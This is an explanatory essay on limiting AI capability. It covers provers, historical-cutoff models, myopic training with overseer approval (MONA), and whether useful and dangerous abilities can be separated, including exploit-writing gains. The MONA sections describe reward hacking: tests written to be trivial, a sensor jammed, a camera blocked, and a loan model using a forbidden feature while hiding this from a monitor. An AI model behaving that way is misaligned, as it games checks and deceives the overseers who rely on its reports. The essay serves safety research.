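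General models can also do mathematics without Lean. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the company called it a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for the Olympiad. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists graded them. The score is OpenAI's own claim, from a test it ran under the contest's time limits and without internet access or other tools.

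In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from another unreleased model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. The average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians haven't confirmed the claims about famous problems.

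The first corrections came within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a formal version that a computer could check. Press reports call the system a frontier model but don't describe its training, so the release is weaker evidence for general training than the *h1* results. Still, if even a fair share of the proofs hold up, a restricted prover is far behind this system in mathematics, the subject it was trained for.

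### Whether skill at mathematics spreads

A restricted training set limits general ability only if the skills learned from it don't transfer to other subjects. Finding a proof involves planning, dividing a problem into parts and abandoning dead ends, all of which are useful elsewhere. If a network trained on proofs learned these skills in a general form, a little further training on ordinary text might make it a capable reasoner about other subjects.

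AlphaProof offers little evidence either way, because its network produces only Lean tactics and estimates of remaining steps. Its ability was uneven even within mathematics. With training on variants, it solved 75.7% of past Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement. This might mean skill doesn't carry over well between branches. But on one test Gemini translated only 33% of combinatorics problems correctly, compared with 81% in algebra, so the network may have had poorer material to learn from.

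Evidence from general models is also indirect. Reasoning training barely improved fiction writing in Epoch AI's comparison, which suggests that its benefits don't extend to every kind of task. However, The Decoder reports that an OpenAI researcher said the reinforcement learning system behind the Olympiad model also helped to train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. That shows that one training method works in several subjects, but not that learning mathematics made the models better at other subjects.

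All of these models had already been trained on a huge amount of general text, so training on mathematics may have strengthened abilities they already had. A more direct test would be to train one network on mathematics alone, then train it and an untrained network on the same small amount of ordinary text and compare how quickly they learn. Until this is clearer, a developer can't assume that a very strong prover would still be limited to proving theorems after fine-tuning.

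### Somebody has to state the question

A theorem prover can work only on a question that somebody has stated formally. *OpenProver* (2026) describes a system that searches for proofs in ordinary language and in Lean, but the user must supply the formal statement for the Lean part. The paper notes that formalising a proof is often harder than finding the informal one. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) turned the main results of two research papers into checked proofs, but it too started from a separate file of target statements. In new research, the necessary concepts may not exist in Lean. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that somebody then has to define them and check that the definitions match the source.

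Experts find formalising problem statements difficult. One problem at the 2024 Olympiad concerned a snail crossing a board with hidden monsters on it. A teenager can understand it in a minute, but the specialists working with AlphaProof failed to formalise it on the first day. Published formal statements also contain errors. While working through a collection of formalised conjectures, the *h1* system disproved a version of the Poincaré conjecture that was false because it left out a hypothesis. Mathematicians have known the conjecture itself to be true for two decades.

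The translation is even harder outside mathematics. "Is this bridge safe?" becomes a theorem only after someone has written down the loads, the strength of the materials, the behaviour of the soil and the acceptable risk, and the proof covers only what they wrote. Software is the most promising exception, because a program is already formal and people can often state at least part of what it should do. Hubert and colleagues mention CompCert, a formally verified compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions).

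A general language model is the obvious tool for translating everyday questions into formal statements, and AlphaProof's developers used one for translation. But this puts a model of people back into the system. It could still be safer than using one general system for everything, if the translator is fairly weak and only the prover is strong. People would still have to notice misleading formal statements themselves.

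Some purely mathematical answers are dangerous too. A fast method for factoring large numbers would break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and private messages, and finding one requires no knowledge of people.

### Models that stop in 1913

Training only on text from before a cutoff date selects almost the opposite data from STEM AI, because old books contain a lot about people but nothing about the present. Researchers have built many models this way, mainly to study history or to test forecasts of events whose outcomes the model has not seen in training. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several others, including ChronoGPT, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

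These models are relevant to safety because a predictor might write as a hostile AI would, a concern raised in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Text from before the First World War gives a model hardly any basis for predicting an AI author. It also leaves out nuclear fission, genetic engineering and computers, but it does cover poisons, explosives and many ways of deceiving people.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. It has 7.24 billion parameters. Nearly all of its 54 billion tokens came from scanned library books, with small additions such as parliamentary debates and trials at the Old Bailey. They compared it with other models on multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 25%:

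| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier school science | Harder school science | Choosing how a passage continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

GPT-2 XL beat TypewriterLM on two of the three tests and matched it on the third, with about a fifth of the parameters, so Luo and colleagues are generous to call TypewriterLM's performance competitive. Part of the gap comes from the tests, which use modern language and assume some modern knowledge. Scanning errors in the old books probably lowered its scores too.

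A shortage of text is a deeper problem. By the original Chinchilla formula, one pass over 54 billion tokens leaves a data penalty of about 0.41 nats, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. TypewriterLM went over its text 2.59 times, which would reduce the penalty to about 0.31 if repeated text were as good as new. The formula comes from modern text, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, an early cutoff also caps the data, and developers can't get around the cap by collecting more because the supply of text from before 1913 is fixed. A later cutoff allows more text. Talkie-1930 trained on 260 billion tokens and did better on all three tests, though it is also a larger model.

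Keeping later facts out of old text is hard. Libraries stamp their books and add catalogue entries, editors add notes, and scanning companies add their names. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues wrote rules to remove such material but acknowledge that some probably remains. Talkie-1930 could name who was president of the United States in 1936.

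To check the cutoffs, they gave the models short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how well each model predicted the text. The historical models did worse on events after their cutoffs, while the performance of Llama 3.1, a modern model, changed little across the period. This is good evidence that the cutoffs work on average, but individual facts from after a cutoff could still have leaked into the training data.

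Later facts can also enter after pretraining. Instruction tuning usually relies on examples written by people or current AI systems, and these bring in modern words and ideas. Luo and colleagues therefore built the answers in their examples from old documents. Apart from common function words such as "the", an answer could contain only words from its source passage. Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, which people then reviewed, so a little modern influence may have got in. Fine-tuning a modern model to write like a Victorian would be much easier. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of classical Chinese, doesn't count this as a cutoff, because the modern model was trained on text about later events.

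A user can deliberately undo the model's ignorance by putting a modern textbook in the prompt or by training the model further. Further training may not bring it fully up to date. *Wieszcz-XIX* cites an earlier study which found that more pretraining recovers only part of what models lose on text from outside their period. But a user who wants help with one modern technique needs the model to learn only what is relevant to that technique.

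A strong enough model might work out later nuclear physics without a textbook, because by 1913 physicists had already published work on radioactivity and the equivalence of mass and energy. TypewriterLM is nowhere near doing so, since it barely beats guessing on the harder school science questions. It is useful for studying how people wrote and thought before the First World War, but it can't write software or recommend an antibiotic.

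## Myopic training, which rewards only the next step

Restricting the training text limits what a model knows. A developer can also limit the training reward through myopic training, which rewards each action only for its immediate result and so never reinforces an action because of its later effects. Hubinger suggested a similar limit for any optimisation process inside a STEM AI.

Myopic training appeals to safety researchers because many of the things they fear from a capable AI take effort now and bring a benefit only later. Examples include disabling a monitor and winning an operator's trust in order to abuse it. If training has never rewarded an agent for later benefits, the agent has less reason to do either.

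### The two objectives

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Ordinary training favours actions at step i that lead to a high expected return:

$$G_i = r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T$$

Here r_i is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to zero, which leaves only

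$$G_i = r_i$$

Suppose a maintenance robot can patch a leaking roof for a reward of 1 now, or clear the gutters for a reward of 10 two steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, clearing the gutters is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so ordinary training favours it. Myopic training sets γ = 0, which makes clearing the gutters worth nothing, so the robot learns to patch the roof.

Myopic training needs a discount factor of zero, not just a low one. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away still counts for about 0.5% of its value, so a large enough reward at that distance can outweigh anything available now.

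### Is a text predictor myopic?

Next-token prediction looks myopic, because training scores each prediction on a single token. But in a transformer, the computation at one token leaves behind intermediate results, called hidden states, which the model reads when it predicts later tokens. Training therefore also adjusts the earlier computation to improve the later predictions. If θ_i stands for the model's parameters as it uses them at position i, and ℓ_j for the loss at position j, the total gradient (the direction in which the loss changes) is

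$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with j = i concern the present token, while those with j > i reward computation at the present token for helping with a later one.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained models without the second group of terms and measured how much worse they became. Earlier researchers had found that hidden states contain information about tokens several places ahead. The model may compute something it doesn't need yet because it will help later, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, or whatever helps with the present token may happen to help later too, which they call breadcrumbs. A myopically trained model can use breadcrumbs, but nothing in its training encourages pre-caching.

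The first experiment used an artificial task that small networks could do well only by pre-caching. At each position the model received a random number and had to either repeat it or add up a sine function of each of the ten previous numbers. A two-layer network has trouble computing ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when the sum is required. When 30% of positions required the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.003, while the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even when only 1% of positions required the sum, although each sine then had about a 90% chance of never being needed.

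English text required much less preparation. A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design reached a loss of 3.28 nats with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. At this size, breadcrumbs seem to explain most of what looks like planning.

The gap widened with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size Wu and colleagues tried. They take this as evidence that pre-caching matters more in larger models. But they started these runs from models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from switching methods partway. They also trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which are too short to reveal a plan that covers a page.

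How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimated how much information a model's computation on a prompt carries about each token it later writes. This information decreased steadily with distance on text generated from a formal grammar. It remained fairly high for distant tokens on a task where working backwards from the goal helps, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

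A text predictor can therefore learn to compute ahead, but ordinary pretraining doesn't reward it for influencing later text, because the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts. This protection disappears once predictions can affect the text or events that the system will later have to predict.

### Predictors that change what they predict

Suppose a news site trains a system to predict which articles its readers will click, shows them the articles the system recommends, and keeps training on the results. The system can score better by learning to predict its readers more accurately, but also if its recommendations drive away readers whose tastes are hard to predict or make the remaining readers' tastes more uniform. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learning systems improve their scores in the second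 way.

A myopic learner should not find it, because the improvement in accuracy comes later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, meaning that it exists in the environment but the learning method doesn't respond to it. They built two small tests of whether an incentive stays hidden.

In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss at the current step. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly zero at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and removes the other number's variance from the next step's loss, so a learner that looked one step further could reduce its total loss this way.

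In the second test, an agent repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. A myopic agent should always defect, so in this unusual case defection is the safe result.

Simple myopic learners almost always passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but selection favoured those whose earlier actions had set up good results, and copying spread their behaviour. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

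Even without selection, setting γ to zero wasn't always enough to prevent cooperation. In three of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates each action's value from past rewards, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so Q-learning can credit the current move with a reward that the previous move earned.

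Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, designed so that its recommendations changed readers' interests. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but readers' interests drifted faster and further. This happened only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit their influence on readers. Because the design already included drift, the finding is that selection increased it.

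Rotating the learners among several copies of the environment meant that each learner's investments benefited another learner. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the news simulation.

These results mean that the requirement for myopia applies to the whole development process. If a company trains ten assistants with γ = 0, tries each on customers for a month and keeps the one with the best retention, it is selecting for effects that take a month to appear. The developers may not think of this as training, but it can favour the same behaviour.

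### Letting the overseer look ahead

The robot that never clears the gutters shows what is wrong with pure myopia. An agent that gets no credit for later results will neglect preparation, and most useful work involves some. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose supplying the foresight through an overseer. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the researchers worked at Google DeepMind. At each step, the overseer judges how useful the action will be later and adds that judgement to the immediate reward. The agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

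$$r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

where s_i is the current state, r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval reward. The overseer has to judge in advance, without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the robot's third option is to jam the sensor that inspects its repairs and then collect a reward of 100 for work it hasn't done. The overseer gives clearing the gutters a score of 8 because the benefit is clear, but sees no use in jamming the sensor.

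| Action | Reward now | Reward two steps later | Approval | Full return (γ = 0.9) | Reward now plus approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the roof | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear the gutters | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8.1 | 8 |
| Jam the sensor | 0 | 100 | 0 | 81 | 0 |

Ordinary training teaches the robot to jam the sensor, purely myopic training teaches it to patch, and MONA teaches it to clear the gutters. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the sabotage, as long as jamming the sensor doesn't look useful.

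Jamming the sensor is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. MONA addresses multi-step reward hacking, where no single step is enough to get the high reward.

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precisely with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each decision to the things it affects. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that quantity, to a reward that counts for that decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action a_i can affect any later reward r_j along the path

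$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

In this diagram, s_i is the state that the action affects first. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end, because later rewards count towards its decision. Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper states that a MONA agent has a control incentive only over s_i and the two parts of the present reward. Later rewards don't count towards its decision, so no path through later states leads to a reward that counts.

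The theorem assumes that the diagram is right, and in particular that approval does not depend on later events. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval itself. If the robot can pass off jamming the sensor as routine cleaning, and the overseer rates that action 9, MONA will train the robot to jam the sensor.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments where they knew a multi-step hack was possible. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected what the agent learned about the first.

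In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the tests it passed. One problem was to determine whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. An agent could write ten correct tests whose answers are all "yes", then a program that always returns "yes".

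Ordinary training led to such hacks. The measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on tests the agent never saw. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs did much better on those tests. Ten runs of each method showed this pattern. Agents tried the hack during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

The researchers had to tell Gemini to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it already solved such problems too well to leave room for improvement. They think this affected what Gemini tried during training, so the experiment is better evidence of how the incentives work than of how often such hacks would occur in practice.

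In the second environment, a language model reviewed simulated loan applications. Under ordinary training, it learned to use a characteristic it was supposed to ignore, and to do so without alerting a monitor. It didn't learn this under MONA.

The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. If the agent first blocked the camera with a box, it could push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Each box added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.01, so the hack increased the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents trained with a long enough horizon learned the hack, but the fully myopic agent didn't.

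Farquhar and colleagues also used the grid to test how good the approval has to be. They added random noise to perfect approval, which they calculated from an agent that behaved as intended. With more noise, the fully myopic agent did the task less reliably. It could recover if the researchers let it count rewards a few steps ahead and used approval only beyond that point. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon let the agent do the task well without blocking the camera.

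That result is less reassuring for a developer who can't recognise the hack. The researchers knew what blocking the camera looked like, so they could see where the safe range of horizons ended. A developer who lengthens the horizon until measured performance looks good may go past that point, because a successful hack also raises measured performance.

### Approval that depends on results

The most obvious way to improve approval is to check what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment. After each first step, they had a frozen model, which training no longer changed, finish the task, and they used the final result as the approval for that step. The agent again learned to use the forbidden characteristic, even though its own training was still myopic. It no longer had an incentive to cooperate with its later self, but it had one to influence the frozen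 model.

Farquhar and colleagues rank other sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who asks whether the action would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this rules out anything the overseer couldn't carry out. An overseer could instead judge whether the action will help the agent finish, which is still fairly safe because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have produced. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second approach to be the right choice in many cases.

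A more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, might allow cleverer plans, but it can also reintroduce hacks, because traders who notice that a hack will earn a high reward have a reason to bet on it, whether or not anyone wanted it. At the far end of the ranking, the overseer runs the whole episode in the real world and rewards the first action according to the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

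Some dependence on outcomes may be hard to avoid over a long project. Overseers who never learn how their approved plans turned out won't get better at approving them. But if they learn the outcomes and start to favour the kinds of steps that tend to precede high scores, they could have the same effect as the selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. This selection would probably be slower and weaker, since people can ask why a plan succeeded before they approve another like it.

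### What the agent can still do

Myopia limits what training encourages a system to pursue but not what the system can do, so it doesn't bound capability the way a compute cap does. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA agents could have strongly superhuman capabilities. They prove that if approval perfectly reflects the best achievable future, MONA produces an optimal agent. If approval reflects the results an expert would get by continuing from each state, the agent does at least as well as that expert. An agent might understand how a hack would work and still never learn to carry it out, because training didn't reward it for doing so.

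For the same reason, myopic training gives little protection against misuse. Whoever runs the training decides which steps to approve, and if they want a weapon, they will approve the steps towards one.

Myopic training also doesn't rule out harm within a single step. In the programming environment, an agent could skip the first half of the hack and write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. MONA doesn't discourage this, or flattery in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do anything unacceptably dangerous in it. More capable agents need smaller steps, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a system far more capable than people.

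A language model trained myopically can still make long plans, because it starts with whatever tendencies it picked up from human text, which is full of people pursuing goals for years. MONA doesn't add an incentive for multi-step hacks, but it doesn't remove an existing tendency toward them either. A myopic agent can also stumble into a long-term strategy if every step happens to look good in the short term. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a training process that searches for such strategies.

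Further training could undo the restriction. In *h1: Bootstrapping LLMs to Reason over Longer Horizons via Reinforcement Learning*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems together so that each answer became an input to the next. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding only the final answer. Each stage used 200 training steps and 200 examples. The model's accuracy rose from 3.57% to 9.82% on chains of five and from 6.70% to 18.77% on chains of four.

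The starting model hadn't been trained myopically, so this doesn't directly test whether myopia can be reversed. But it suggests that someone with the model's parameters could extend its horizon by building long tasks out of short ones and rewarding the results, without needing a rare collection of long tasks.

### The cost of short horizons

Three recent experiments give a rough idea of how much usefulness depends on long horizons, although none of them used approval rewards. In *h1*, training only on single problems raised accuracy on chains of two from 35.06% to 39.42%, while training on chains of one and then two raised it to 56.22%. The original model answered 82.79% of single problems correctly, so if errors were independent it should have solved 0.8279², or about 69%, of the chains of two, but it solved about half that many. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to skills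 that single problems don't teach, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

Short demonstrations have a similar drawback. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use the command line by imitating a stronger model. They cut off each demonstration after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, then gave the trained model eight attempts at every task in a standard test.

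| Length of demonstration kept | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least six times in eight | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 78 | 24 | 4 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 tokens | 97 | 25 | 8 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 tokens | 111 | 29 | 9 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 tokens | 110 | 26 | 9 | 51 hours |

The model trained on the shortest demonstrations had 70% as many successes as the best model, but it reliably solved fewer than half as many tasks. It tended to give up too early, probably because it had seen few examples of recovering from a mistake late in a task. The longest demonstrations brought no further gain overall, and the model trained on them sometimes kept working longer than it needed to. Data quality may partly explain this levelling off. When Dang and colleagues trained on short demonstrations first and then added selected longer ones, successes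 at 16,000 tokens rose from 110 to 126.

In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found the same general pattern in reinforcement learning. They limited how many times an agent could interact with its environment in each training attempt, and counted the attempt as a failure if the agent ran out. Success rose with the limit and then levelled off, so limits below that plateau held the agent back. The limit at which the plateau begins depends on the tasks and the agent's ability, and may rise as the agent improves.

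Together these experiments suggest that limiting the horizon reduces capability only a little unless the limit is severe. They probably overstate how much capability MONA loses, because they shorten the tasks or demonstrations themselves, whereas MONA agents can practise tasks of any length. MONA agents get no credit for later results, but well-judged approval from the overseer can replace some of it. A step can also contain a lot of reasoning. Each of Motwani and colleagues' chains fits into a single response, so a developer using myopic training could treat the whole chain as one step and reward the final answer, provided the overseer accepts steps that large.

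Judging every step takes a lot of human time. If training requires 100,000 attempts at a 20-step task, and each step takes one minute to judge, people would need about 33,000 hours to judge them all. Developers would more likely train a model to imitate the overseer's approval, and the agent could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

Even when the overseer's approval is excellent, the agent won't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, and more effort can't fix this. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised how good it was only after the game. An overseer judging the move in advance would have given it little approval. The players' confusion didn't matter for safety, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. In a task with an imperfect score, a baffling move might be brilliant or the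 start of a hack, and people may not be able to tell which.

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of early 2025 systems to improve their monitoring before turning to MONA, while people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it, which they compare to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

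## Whether useful and dangerous abilities can be separated

Stopping at a chosen loss and capping compute both limit general ability, so they work only if a system becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. The limit has to lie between u, the lowest level of general ability at which a system can do the work its developer wants, and d, the lowest level at which it could do serious harm. This requires u to be lower than d.

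A selective bound, such as a filter that removes virology, works only if a system can be strong in most subjects while staying weak in one.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI can be broadly useful without requiring a dangerous system. People mostly want services from AI, such as translation, search or speech recognition. Each service has a bounded task, and Drexler argues that developers could provide nearly everything people want by combining such services. One service would be developing new ones, so the collection could keep growing without a single all-purpose agent at its centre.

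Drexler's main example is translation. A translator takes in a text and returns another, and then its task is over. Deep knowledge of psychology, chemistry and engineering would help it translate better, but Drexler expects that optimising the system for quality and efficiency would direct all its computation to translating. Unlike the designers of a STEM AI, he would therefore limit the system's task without limiting its knowledge.

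Drexler also separates the ability to learn from competence, meaning what a system can already do. In people the two go together, because the brain that learned a job also does it. An AI developer can use a powerful learning program to produce a system, then release that system without the learning program. Even a program that could learn anything has limited time, data and computation, so each system it produces will be competent at some things and not at others. A developer could therefore have a very strong learning program and still release only products that are weak outside their own tasks.

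Since 2019, the industry has mostly moved from specialised models to general ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that models trained on general web text overtook the specialised systems that had dominated language tasks, and that most leading models are now at least intended to do everything. Models can also learn after training from text they are given, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did when given an abstract.

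The argument also deals more with what AI systems might choose to do than with what people might do with them. Drexler warns that AI services could empower bad actors and make it easier to build dangerous agents. A molecule designer, a toxicity predictor and a laboratory scheduler might each be harmless alone, but someone could combine them to make a poison. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) go further than Drexler and hold that a predictor without goals needs no capability limit.

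### Whether abilities rise together

The opposing view is that valuable work and serious harm draw on the same skills. To fix a bug, a programmer reads unfamiliar code, guesses how it will behave with unexpected input, and tests the guess. An attacker looking for a vulnerability does the same. Planning a vaccine trial and planning a poisoning both require putting steps in order, anticipating delays and recovering from mistakes. If this view is right, developers can't make a system much better at the useful task without also making it better at the harmful one.

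Test scores provide some evidence on whether abilities can be separated. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They use "general intelligence" to describe these correlations, not the number of things a person can do, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. AI models show a similar pattern. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

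Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released at different times. Epoch AI cautions that correlations will be higher when benchmarks have few results spread over many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

In the post on "Claudiness", Epoch AI used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first such sum, or component, accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. The second was much weaker and on the border of statistical significance. It separated models good at working on a computer over many steps from models good at vision and hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's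 Claude models, hence the name. The remaining components looked like noise.

One factor explains about half of the variation, and little of the rest has a clear pattern. The estimate isn't very firm, because most models haven't taken most of the tests. Epoch AI filled the gaps with the scores of similar models, which may make the pattern look tidier than it is. Also, the twelve benchmarks with the most weight in the main factor don't test hacking or weapons.

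Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the main factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

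Different bounds would work in each world. In a deep world, a developer couldn't remove one skill and keep the rest, but capping general ability would at least limit the dangerous skills along with everything else. In a contingent world, a developer could avoid a dangerous ability by not working on it, but capping average scores would give little assurance about any particular danger.

Neither explanation determines the distance between u and d. Even if two abilities always improve together, one can become useful at a very different point from where the other becomes dangerous.

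### From writing software to breaking into it

The best evidence comes from programming. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives the cyber abilities as the main reason. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed the advance in its own tests, where Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to.

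In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a programme to share the model with defenders, Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. On the programme's main page, Anthropic calls the model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability", because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find flaws in it. SoftwareReviews' *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* quotes a similar statement from another Anthropic post and concludes that the abilities didn't come from targeted security training.

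That conclusion is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The system card describes the training data only as a mix of web text, other datasets and text written by other models, without a breakdown by subject. Nobody has published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on less security material. The AI Security Institute's tests confirm how strong the ability is but don't show where it came from.

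The change from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model two months earlier, also shows how quickly a gap between useful and dangerous ability can close. These figures come from the system card and from Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known vulnerabilities from a description (1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
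| Writing a working exploit for a given vulnerability (898 tasks, two hours each) | 15 tasks | 157 tasks |
| Gaining full control of a browser's JavaScript engine (41 vulnerabilities) | 0 | 21 |

Reproducing a vulnerability is useful to defenders, who need to know that a flaw is real before they fix it. That score rose by about a quarter, while the number of working exploits rose tenfold. An exploit probably takes many steps in a row, and a small improvement in each step then adds up. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and a model's chance of getting each one right equals its score in the first row. The chance of completing all ten is

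$$0.67^{10} \approx 1.8\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.83^{10} \approx 15.5\%$$

The measured rates for the second row were 1.7% and 17.5%. The number ten was chosen to fit these rates, so the match is not evidence of how exploits work, but it shows how steady progress in a general skill could produce a sudden jump in a dangerous one. Success rates on useful tasks with many steps, such as writing a whole program, would jump for the same reason.

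Opus 4.6 seems to have been in the range that a capability bound needs, where a model is useful but not yet dangerous. It helped Mozilla find and patch several vulnerabilities in Firefox, but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A developer who had stopped there would have had a good tool for defenders that was of little use for attacks, but Anthropic's next leading model was past that point.

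Models have also improved quickly at exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital currency. Cheng and colleagues found that the amount of simulated money that models could steal this way had doubled every 0.7 months since late 2025. At that rate, a developer who stopped a factor of three below a danger threshold would be about five weeks of progress short of it. The test used only 12 contracts, and Mythos Preview exploited all of them, so the trend can't continue on the same test.

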